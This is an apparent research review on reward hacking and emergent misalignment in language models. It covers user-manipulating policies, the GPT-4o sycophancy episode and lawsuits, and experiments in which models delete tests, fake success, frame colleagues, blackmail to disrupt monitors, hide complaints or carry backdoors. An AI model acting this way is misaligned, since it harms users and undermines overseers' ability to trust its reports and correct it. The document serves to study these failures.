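In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter mostly let this through. The filter removed harmful therapy and political conversations more successfully, but a policy trained only on the remaining borderline cases still learned to give plainly harmful answers.

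This resembles Gleave's worry that correction might only teach a policy to hide better, but differs in that the filter was in place from the start, so training never had to correct an established habit of lying. Training reinforced whichever way of avoiding bad ratings got past the filter. For a traveller who wanted a ticket, though, being steered away may be worse than a false confirmation, which she would discover when she looked for the ticket.

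It is hard to say whether these policies were trying to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy policy write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The reasoning often also endorsed deceiving the user for the user's benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

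### Whether larger models exploit users more

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and political conversations to find out which models are most at risk. They trained 11 chat models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B produced the users' ratings, and GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harm. The harm score measured how strongly the answer encouraged the problem behaviour in the therapy and advice conversations, and how far it took the user's side in the political ones.

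For each model they calculated

$$\text{exploitation gap} = H_{\text{manipulable}} - H_{\text{other}}$$

where $H$ is the average harm score for each group of users, and recorded the largest gap during training. A model that encouraged everyone equally would have a gap of zero, so the measure picks out selective exploitation. They then compared the ranking of models by gap with the ranking by size. A correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model exploited users more than every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse.

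| | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy could use to identify manipulable users | Notes on their character | A tone that seeks validation | Firmly partisan wording |
| Correlation of gap with model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Correlation of gap with a good score on a sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy conversations and more harmful in the other two. The contrast between therapy and advice is surprising because in both, someone is considering a harmful act and a chatbot responds.

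To explain why model size had different effects in the advice and therapy conversations, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice conversations step by step until they resembled the therapy ones. Telling the policy that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability had a small and unreliable effect. When they also removed the differences in writing style between the two groups of users, larger models came out safer, much as in the original therapy conversations. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that a user needs care, but are also better at picking up hints about what the user wants to hear.

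The therapy and advice results do not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the therapy correlation between −0.94 and −0.82, and the advice correlation at +0.60 or above. The political correlation fell as low as +0.12 in the same test. Five of the 11 models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, and all 11 are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results cannot show how the largest current models would behave.

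Developers would like to know in advance which models are at risk, but most of the seven kinds of safety benchmark that Eshuijs and colleagues tested did not reliably predict the gaps. The sycophancy benchmark predicted them strongly, but only for the advice conversations. A benchmark for discriminatory decisions reached statistical significance twice, but models that scored well on it exploited therapy users less and political users more.

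The models' initial behaviour was also a poor guide to how they would behave after training. In the therapy conversations, the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with a gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed at zero for the first half of training, then changed quickly and ended up exploiting users more than the two models smaller than it.

### How learning from its own outputs can protect a model

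Eshuijs and colleagues trained their models on-policy, meaning that each model learned only from answers it had written itself. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model wrote five answers to each prompt. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the model doesn't tell a user to keep drinking in any of the five answers, training cannot reinforce that advice, however much the user would have liked it.

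Over a full run, each model gave about 1,500 answers to about 300 prompts from manipulable users. If a model gave harmful encouragement once in 100 answers, training would have about 15 examples to reinforce. At a rate of once in 100,000, there would be only a 1.5% chance of getting even one example. Safety training that makes harmful answers very rare can therefore protect a model during later training, even when harmful answers get higher ratings.

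The protection can weaken because training changes what the policy writes. Warm answers might earn high ratings and become more common, and slightly warmer ones might then contain some encouragement. Something similar may have happened to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited exploitation at first but later failed to do so.

To check whether the protection came from safety training or from size, they trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters, without prior chat or safety training, on the therapy conversations. Both developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This difference is what we would expect if safety training was responsible, though they tested only two base models.

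It also helped that the policies could please therapy users harmlessly, for instance by asking them questions. Harm scores explained only 5% of the variation in manipulable users' ratings in the therapy conversations, compared with 29% for advice and 65% for politics. A policy had few ways to get high ratings from a partisan other than agreeing. These figures cover only the answers the models wrote, so they do not show how the simulated users would have rated more harmful ones.

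On-policy training does not by itself prevent harmful behavior, since the policies in Williams and colleagues' experiments also learned from their own conversations and quickly became harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how KTO selected the examples. Each round produced 160 conversations, and the ten with the highest ratings became positive examples. If 1% of the conversations were harmful and those had the highest ratings, they would make up 16% of the positive examples.

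Off-policy training, in which a model learns from text it did not write, might remove the protection altogether, because it can teach the model answers it would never have tried. Eshuijs and colleagues make this argument but have not measured the effect, since they used only GRPO, an on-policy method.

Language models supplied the ratings in both experiments, and neither team studied real users. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate a sample of the same answers from the users' point of view, its ratings came within one point of the originals only 12% of the time. The two models agreed much more often about harm, at 82%. The harm scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, but two models rating from the same user's point of view can give quite different scores, and a real user's ratings may differ from both.

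Williams and colleagues cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and reason that users should be even easier to exploit than paid raters. The objections to that study's reading task weaken this evidence, but they don't apply to its programming result. Better evidence about real users comes from an update OpenAI released to hundreds of millions of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

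On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day everyone had it. Users found that it praised nearly everything they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

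Suppose a user plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a model for its opinion. The main reward signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher. Adding the ratings with a quarter of the total weight cuts the candid answer's lead from 1 to $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$. If another change takes 0.4 off that lead, the candid answer falls behind and training starts to favour flattery. The candid answer would have kept its lead after either change alone.

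OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

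By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users went well.

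OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the thumbs signal from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because researchers don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

### Whether the update was costly or dangerous

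The sceptic could fairly cite this episode as support. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model as "too sycophantic and annoying". People noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI reversed the update within a day of deciding to. Nothing in the company's accounts suggests that the model was pursuing approval as a goal of its own. The update mostly looks costly rather than dangerous on three of the four questions that separate the two kinds of failure: whether people notice the failure, whether they can undo it, and whether the system works to cause it.

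Severity is harder to judge, because nobody has published a figure for how many users got into serious trouble by following the model's bad advice. OpenAI said that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky conduct. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if one in a million had got into serious trouble this way, that would have been 500 people, and restoring the old model would not have helped them.

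The quick correction also depended on the flattery being obvious. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, as the policies in the therapy experiment did, the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about, and the people affected would mostly have been pleased. On the public evidence, the withdrawn update was a costly failure, with an unknown amount of serious harm in some cases. The same reward signals could have produced a much more dangerous failure without any change in the training method.

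OpenAI's decision to launch is also evidence against leaving such problems to the market. The early commercial signal favoured the exploit, and this changed only with the wider reaction after launch.

### Reports and lawsuits about harm to users

GPT-4o's problems began before the April update and continued after OpenAI rolled it back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that Altman and other leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The rollback restored an earlier version of the same model, so it may not have removed whatever prompted those emails.

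The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's extract, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the spring model but lost the argument when trials showed that users kept coming back. This matches OpenAI's own account, in which testers were uneasy and users were content. Return visits have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, because a person who has become dependent on a chatbot returns more often.

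The reporters also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The cases also cannot show how much training on approval contributed, because a model can learn to agree with people from ordinary human text.

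Several lawsuits make stronger claims, which the courts have yet to test. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT reinforced dangerous beliefs and gave harmful medical advice as a result. Arizona's attorney general came closest to blaming the training, alleging in a press release that ChatGPT has "a trained tendency toward agreement" strong enough to overwhelm its safeguards (quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026).

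OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another suit, filed in San Francisco, over Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine, told her not to mention it to her doctor, and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died, more than nine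 months after it withdrew the sycophantic update.

If the allegations are true, the chatbot supported what a user wanted to do, as in the therapy experiment, and the harm came weeks later. But the parents' case rests mainly on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which they say should have barred advice about prescription drugs. They could win without showing that user ratings influenced the advice. To support its claim about training, Arizona would need evidence of which reward signals shaped the model and how much weight each had, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights.

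## Whether small exploits lead to wider misconduct

Gleave's central concern in the 2023 exchange was that a policy that learns an exploit may also learn something broader as a side effect. For example, a chatbot that learns to flatter its users may learn only that, or it may also become willing to give any grader whatever earns a good grade, which could cause harm in tasks unrelated to flattery.

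### Gleave's argument

Gleave feared that mistakenly rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen a part of the system "that is actively opposed to our interests". He was unsure whether penalising the behaviour later would remove that part or teach it to hide.

A small exploit becomes dangerous only if the reward strengthens a more general tendency, and that tendency does harm where the exploit would not and survives correction. "Actively opposed" is also a strong description. A policy that apologises too often has some tendency that produces the apologies, but we would not normally call that tendency hostile.

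Suppose a coding agent has learned to delete tests that its program fails, and does so in 40% of tasks. The developers penalise every deletion that an automatic checker detects, until the rate in checked tasks falls to 1%. To find out how the penalty changed the agent's behaviour, they need to examine situations the penalty never covered.

| Where the developers look | If the penalty removed the tendency | If the penalty taught the agent to hide it |
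|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the checker running | 1% | 1% |
| Tasks where the checker cannot detect deletions | About 1% | Close to 40% |
| Other cheating that nobody penalised, such as faking a log | As rare as in an agent that never cheated | More common than in an agent that never cheated |
| New training that rewards deletions again | The habit returns slowly | The habit returns quickly |

Developers who measured only the checked tasks would see 1% either way. The agent can hide misconduct in this sense without planning to. It may have stopped deleting tests only where the checker can detect the deletions, because the penalty never applied anywhere else.

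### How an exploit could spread

One candidate mechanism is a general habit of working out what the grader checks. An agent that reads the test file before it writes a program will score well on many flawed tasks, so training on a variety of them may reinforce the reading more than any particular trick. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that a policy trained this way comes to represent the evaluator as something separate from the task. Such a habit should produce more cheating wherever there is a score to gain, and little change elsewhere. (A system that pursued reward as its goal would be the extreme case.)

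Training might instead change the model's picture of what kind of assistant it is. In the text that language models learn from, characters who cheat often behave badly in other ways too, so training that makes cheating more likely may also make other bad behavior more likely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If this is right, misconduct should also appear where no reward is at stake, such as in answers to ordinary questions.

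The sceptic mentioned another route, in which exploits make worse behaviour easier to discover, giving training a chance to reinforce it. Suppose an agent would tamper with the program that computes its reward once in a million attempts. There is a 1% chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 attempts. If the agent first learns to edit test files, and tampering then occurs once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten examples that training could reinforce. The agent need not have a hostile character for this to happen, but the worse behaviour becomes common only if training rewards it.

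### From flattery to the reward code

Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of escalation by training language-model assistants on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to exploitation, from simple exploits such as flattery to interference in the reward process. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, assistants that had succeeded at the early exploits were more likely to use the later ones. Some altered their own reward without any training on a task that rewarded this. Eshuijs and colleagues add that standard safety training failed to prevent the spread.

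The most important result is that the model attempted an exploit it hadn't been trained on, because once a model tries an act unprompted, even rarely, further training can reinforce it. But Denison and colleagues arranged the tasks so that each exploit led naturally to the next. Ordinary training may contain flattery and an editable reward program without the steps in between.

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between tasks that did not form such a progression. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a bad answer earned the highest score. Four sets were for training, and the other four, which had more serious exploits, were only for testing. In one training set, the model could agree with a user's false belief, and in another it could pick whichever answer the grader had said would get the most points. In one test set, an email assistant could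 hide a message complaining about its own conduct, and in another a programming assistant could choose code that merely returned the expected answers to three tests.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to each training prompt, with private reasoning that did not affect the score. The researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers and repeated this 15 times. On the four test sets, the model then chose the exploit 2.6 times as often as before. The increase was 19 percentage points for choosing the bad code but only 1 point for hiding the complaint.

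The model's reasoning also changed. In reasoning samples labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model more often considered what its questioner believed and how its answer would be graded. One would expect this if training had strengthened a habit of thinking about the grader.

Training on flattery alone also increased other exploits to some extent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 answers that agreed with the user's opinion, and another on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. The flattering copy exploited more than the other on every set except the code and email tasks, which were the least like flattery.

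As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the model on helpful and honest answers. In most settings this also made it exploit more, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning weakens safeguards. When they fine-tuned the model on artificial examples of exploitation, or put such examples in its prompt, it exploited 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best baseline on new tasks. The figure of 2.6 compares the model only with an earlier version of itself, so exploitation may account for only part of that increase. The tasks were also very easy to exploit, and the model sometimes chose the bad answer before any training.

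### Learning from written examples

Other researchers have looked for wider misconduct by training models on text the models had not written themselves. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its work is graded. The tasks were low-stakes, and many had nothing to do with computers. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) that the models later cheated at new tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that allowed more blatant cheating. Some models, but not all, also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to cheating.

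Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same effect with insecure code. They fine-tuned models to write programs with security holes without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, including claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misconduct that follows from narrow training.

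A habit of studying the grader does not easily explain why a model would claim that humans should be enslaved, since that claim earns no points. A change in the model's picture of the assistant explains it better. But these models learned by imitation, and the experiments don't show whether a policy that discovers its own exploits changes in the same way.

### Experiments on open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a result that Anthropic had reported for its own models, this time using open models. They trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran. In some runs, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they left the loopholes out of the prompt but had first trained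 the model on about 70,000 invented articles and posts that mentioned them.

When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. When only the articles described them, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Golechha and colleagues then tested the cheating policies for wider misconduct. In one test, an AI trading assistant learns that its programme will expand if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can frame one. In another, the AI can use blackmail to stop a new system for monitoring AI models. The table gives the share of misaligned responses in some of the worst runs.

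| Model and source of the loopholes | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor | General questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, articles, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, articles, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, articles, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, articles, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 27% | 7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
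| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4% | 18% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

To check that cheating was responsible, the researchers put other copies through the same training with the loopholes closed. Among models that had learned of the loopholes from articles, Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B was less clear, despite its higher scores, because its control had also become more prone to misconduct. The articles alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B behave worse before any reinforcement learning. In further runs that used both the articles and the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but behaved significantly better than its baseline.

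Wider misconduct appeared in some runs but depended heavily on the model, the test and chance. In two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed, the model framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Golechha and colleagues had replaced the original graders, which sometimes counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned, with one that looked for clear ill intent. The scores would probably have been higher with the original graders.

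Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent link between cheating and wider misconduct in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail, and the prompt described two ways to cheat. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The misconduct score combined the framing and blackmail tests with eight measures from an automated audit, in which another language model engaged the model in long, difficult conversations.

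### When models find the exploits themselves

The experiment closest to Gleave's scenario gave the most reassuring result. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, another large open model, on a wide range of programming environments with loopholes, but did not tell them the loopholes existed. Both models found the loopholes fairly easily, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. On one set of tasks, both models found a trick that worked every time, which the researchers had thought impossible. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

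The cheating spread unevenly to new environments, including a game against the chess program Stockfish. The policies often stopped after trying one exploit or missed an obvious opportunity. In a maze task, a policy could raise its score by finding the file that contained the reward function and exploiting that function. It seldom looked for the file but succeeded the few times it found it.

Wider misconduct barely changed. On six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, both policies scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training. An automated audit found no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training.

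Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make misconduct more likely. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was unacceptable and a clear sign of a misaligned model, but they kept rewarding cheating. Cheating fell at first and then recovered. The model scored about the same on the misconduct tests, though it should have scored worse if defying an instruction teaches a model that it is bad.

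Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of exploits and a mild tendency to use them, but not a general drive to seek reward or a malicious character. This result supports the sceptic's view, at least for these two models. Yudelson and Ivanov do not regard it as evidence that the danger will stay small in future models, and they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had a stronger effect.

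### Why the results differ

The models themselves may account for some of the difference. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI found it unexpectedly hard to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models to cheat, and suspects that these models do not carry the habit from one problem to another. In its fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Yet GPT-OSS models showed almost no wider misconduct in Yudelson and Ivanov's study, so a model's tendency to extend cheating to new problems seems to be separate from its tendency to go from cheating to wider misconduct.

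The training method probably matters more. Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned the same two models on insecure code, and both became broadly misaligned. So the models could become misaligned, but learning to cheat by trial and error did not cause it, perhaps partly because training a policy on its own outputs cannot reinforce behavior it never produces.

Telling a model about the exploits may also make wider misconduct more likely. The runs with the most misconduct all used prompts or invented articles that described the loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such descriptions may lead the model to treat the tricks as a single thing called reward hacking, which it already associates with bad characters. A model that discovers the tricks one at a time may never make the connection. This is plausible, but nobody has run the same model in the same environments with and without the descriptions.

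It is also unclear how the variety of exploits affects misconduct. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models could memorise the tricks because there were only three loopholes, and that more variety would force models to learn something more general and therefore worse. Yudelson and Ivanov used a much wider variety of exploits and found less misconduct. They suggest that a model that memorises one trick might come to represent itself as a cheat, while a model that learns many might not change how it represents itself.

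A firm sense of character could make a model's bad behaviour spread further. Golechha and colleagues note that many open models can't reliably give their own name, and suggest that this may limit how far bad behaviour spreads. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post similarly argued that a model that behaves more consistently across situations should be harder to trick into misconduct, but that a single learned fault should spread further. If so, developers who give their assistants a stable, well-defined character may face a safety trade-off.

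### How closely the tests resemble real training and use

Researchers built all these environments so that models would exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used training sets in which between half and all of the prompts were exploitable, and Jose and Stastny made cheating the only way to pass. In ordinary training, most tasks reward honest work, which should weaken any general lesson that cheating is rewarded, though by how much is unknown. Larger models often learn more from fewer examples, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raise the possibility that a small share of flawed tasks might one day be enough to teach that lesson.

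The worst behaviour was usually uncommon. A rise of 1 percentage point in hidden complaints is a small risk for a single user, but across a million email accounts that each received one complaint, it would mean 10,000 more hidden complaints. A low rate is most reassuring when someone can notice and reverse each case, and hidden complaints are hard to notice.

Hostile statements are weak evidence of hostile actions, because a model that says humans should be enslaved may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The results table from Golechha and colleagues suggests that a model can also take hostile actions while rarely making hostile statements. The policy that framed its colleague in 65% of tests gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions, so developers who relied on those questions would have missed most of the problem.

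The framing and blackmail tests also use fictional scenarios, presented through invented emails, and a model may treat them as fiction or recognise them as tests. Golechha and colleagues found some sign that models recognise them as tests. Telling one of their worst policies that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically. The samples were small and the researchers are not confident in the effect, but if it is real, the measured rates of misconduct may be too low.

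Publication bias, however, may make the link between small exploits and wider misconduct look stronger than it is. Another commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several groups had privately tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and had not published because the attempts failed. Nobody can check how many such attempts there were, but positive results are easier to publish than failures.

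### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

The most informative experiments on how small exploits might lead to wider misconduct change only what the model is told during training. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, train the model as usual, and then remove the instruction before release. The model often behaves better as a result, even though it was trained with an instruction that invited it to cheat.

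Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical account of why. In a simplified version, let $T$ be how often a model shows some trait, such as defying its developers. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} \approx T_{\text{before}} + k\,\big(T_{\text{rewarded}} - T_{\text{instructed}}\big)$$

The first term is the rate without the instruction after training, and the second is the same rate before training. $T_{\text{rewarded}}$ is the rate that training pushes towards, $T_{\text{instructed}}$ is the rate that the instruction produces before training, and $k$ is the share of what the model learns that remains when the instruction is removed.

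Suppose a model shows the trait 2% of the time before training, training pushes that rate towards 90%, and $k$ is 0.5. If the instruction already produces the trait 80% of the time, training has to add only 10 points, and the final rate is $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7\%$. If the instruction produces it only 10% of the time, training has to add 80 points, and the final rate is $2 + 0.5 \times 80 = 42\%$. Wichers and colleagues therefore recommend choosing instructions that bring out the trait strongly, and developers can measure how strongly an instruction does so before any training.

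The same $k$ applies to skills that developers want the model to keep, so if it is too small, useful abilities learned under the instruction will also fail to carry over. Some models also do not follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings was an instruction to play a villainous adviser.

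Jose and Stastny applied the method to cheating. In one prompt, they told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Policies trained with such prompts still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misconduct tests as policies that had never learned to cheat.

Both groups of policies received rewards for the same kind of cheating, but the effect seems to depend on whether the model treats the exploit as a violation. An agent that cheats with its developers' permission has no reason to connect cheating with defying them. If rewarding a bad act always strengthened a hostile part of the model, as in the simplest reading of Gleave's argument, permission should have made no difference. A habit of studying the grader can't explain the result either, since cheating exercises that habit with or without permission.

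Yudelson and Ivanov tried to cause misconduct by forbidding the exploit and failed, which complicates this account. Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit when they trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts. Misconduct in the framing and monitoring tests was highest with prompts that encouraged or permitted cheating. But the low rates and wide error bars make these results hard to interpret, according to a reply to a reader of their post.

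### Whether the model needs to believe it

Jose and Stastny then asked whether developers could permit reward hacking in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix loopholes. By every test the researchers used, the model had learned this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently than the original model had.

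When this model then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the original model, which had never seen the documents. Its runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the original model. The documents had already made the model more willing to disrupt the monitor before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

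A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from cheating. Jose and Stastny suggest that the original training text had linked reward hacking with bad conduct too strongly for the documents to undo, and that so many documents about reward hacking may even have strengthened the association.

To check that documents could influence later learning, the researchers taught the model an association it did not already have. They trained another copy on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After this copy learned to cheat at programming, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that had not seen the documents.

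Better exploits cannot explain this, because consequentialism doesn't help a model pass a programming test. The model had evidently learned which other traits go with cheating, and training it to cheat brought them out too. This is the best evidence that learning an exploit can change a model's wider behaviour by changing its self-image. The evidence comes from one model and one set of problems, and the size of the effect in ordinary training would depend on what the model already associates with cheating. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that these associations may be changing, because newer models learn from text about coding assistants that cheat but mean no harm. Cheating may therefore lead these models towards a milder character.

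### Whether correction removes the tendency or hides it

Inoculation prompting can leave the unwanted behaviour in the model, where certain prompts still trigger it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The trained models rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts but readily did so when prompted with "You are evil". Even a prompt that only mentioned writing insecure code brought out some of the wider misconduct.

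This may be good enough for a chatbot whose users have no reason to supply the cue. It is less reassuring for an agent that works mainly on programming tasks like those in which it learned to cheat. Developers could check by restoring the original training prompt and repeating the misconduct tests, which should show how much misconduct the ordinary prompt hides.

Penalties can also fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave safely in most situations and badly when they saw a trigger. The bad behaviour could survive imitation of safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and so at concealing the behaviour. Gleave feared this outcome, but the researchers had built the hidden behaviour in on purpose, and an exploit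 that a policy picks up by accident may be much easier to remove.

Golechha and colleagues found a milder example in ordinary training when they compared runs with and without a KL penalty. The policy trained with the penalty cheated about as often as the one trained without it, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that policy more honest. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the starting model's while the reward changed the final answer, but the comparison covers very few runs, and Golechha and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

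None of these studies ran the test that would settle Gleave's question. That test would take a policy that had found an exploit without help and begun to misbehave in other ways, penalise the exploit, and then measure conduct that the penalty did not cover. Yudelson and Ivanov came close, but they kept rewarding the exploit while telling the model to stop, and their policies had no wider misconduct to remove.

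Developers can sometimes act before knowing whether small exploits lead to wider misconduct. Llama policies that Jose and Stastny trained with the loopholes closed showed little misconduct, so fixing a loophole before training leaves little to correct. If developers find a loophole later, they can roll the policy back, as Gleave proposed, and retrain it with the loophole closed, but they need to know when the exploit began. A policy that has exploited an unnoticed loophole for thousands of steps may have no clean checkpoint recent enough to be worth returning to.

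## What a planning system might do to get high reward

Rolling back a policy undoes an exploit only if the first use did no lasting harm. Policies usually discover tricks such as padding by trial and error, and each trial gives raters a chance to penalize them. A system that can plan might instead work out from its knowledge of the world that some course of action would score highly, and take it for the first time when real people are affected.

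### Jenner's argument

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, argues that planning could turn an ordinary weakness in a reward model into a catastrophe. To isolate that weakness, he makes generous assumptions about everything else:

1. People judge every outcome correctly when they see it, but their judgements cost too much to use for every action.
2. Developers therefore train a reward model on a sample of judgements, and keep updating it while the policy trains.
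3. The policy pursues a high score from the reward model and has no other aim.
4. The reward model gives wrong scores to some outcomes that are unlike anything in its data.
5. The policy can find actions that lead to such an outcome without ever having tried them.

If the reward model made no errors, this system would do what people want.

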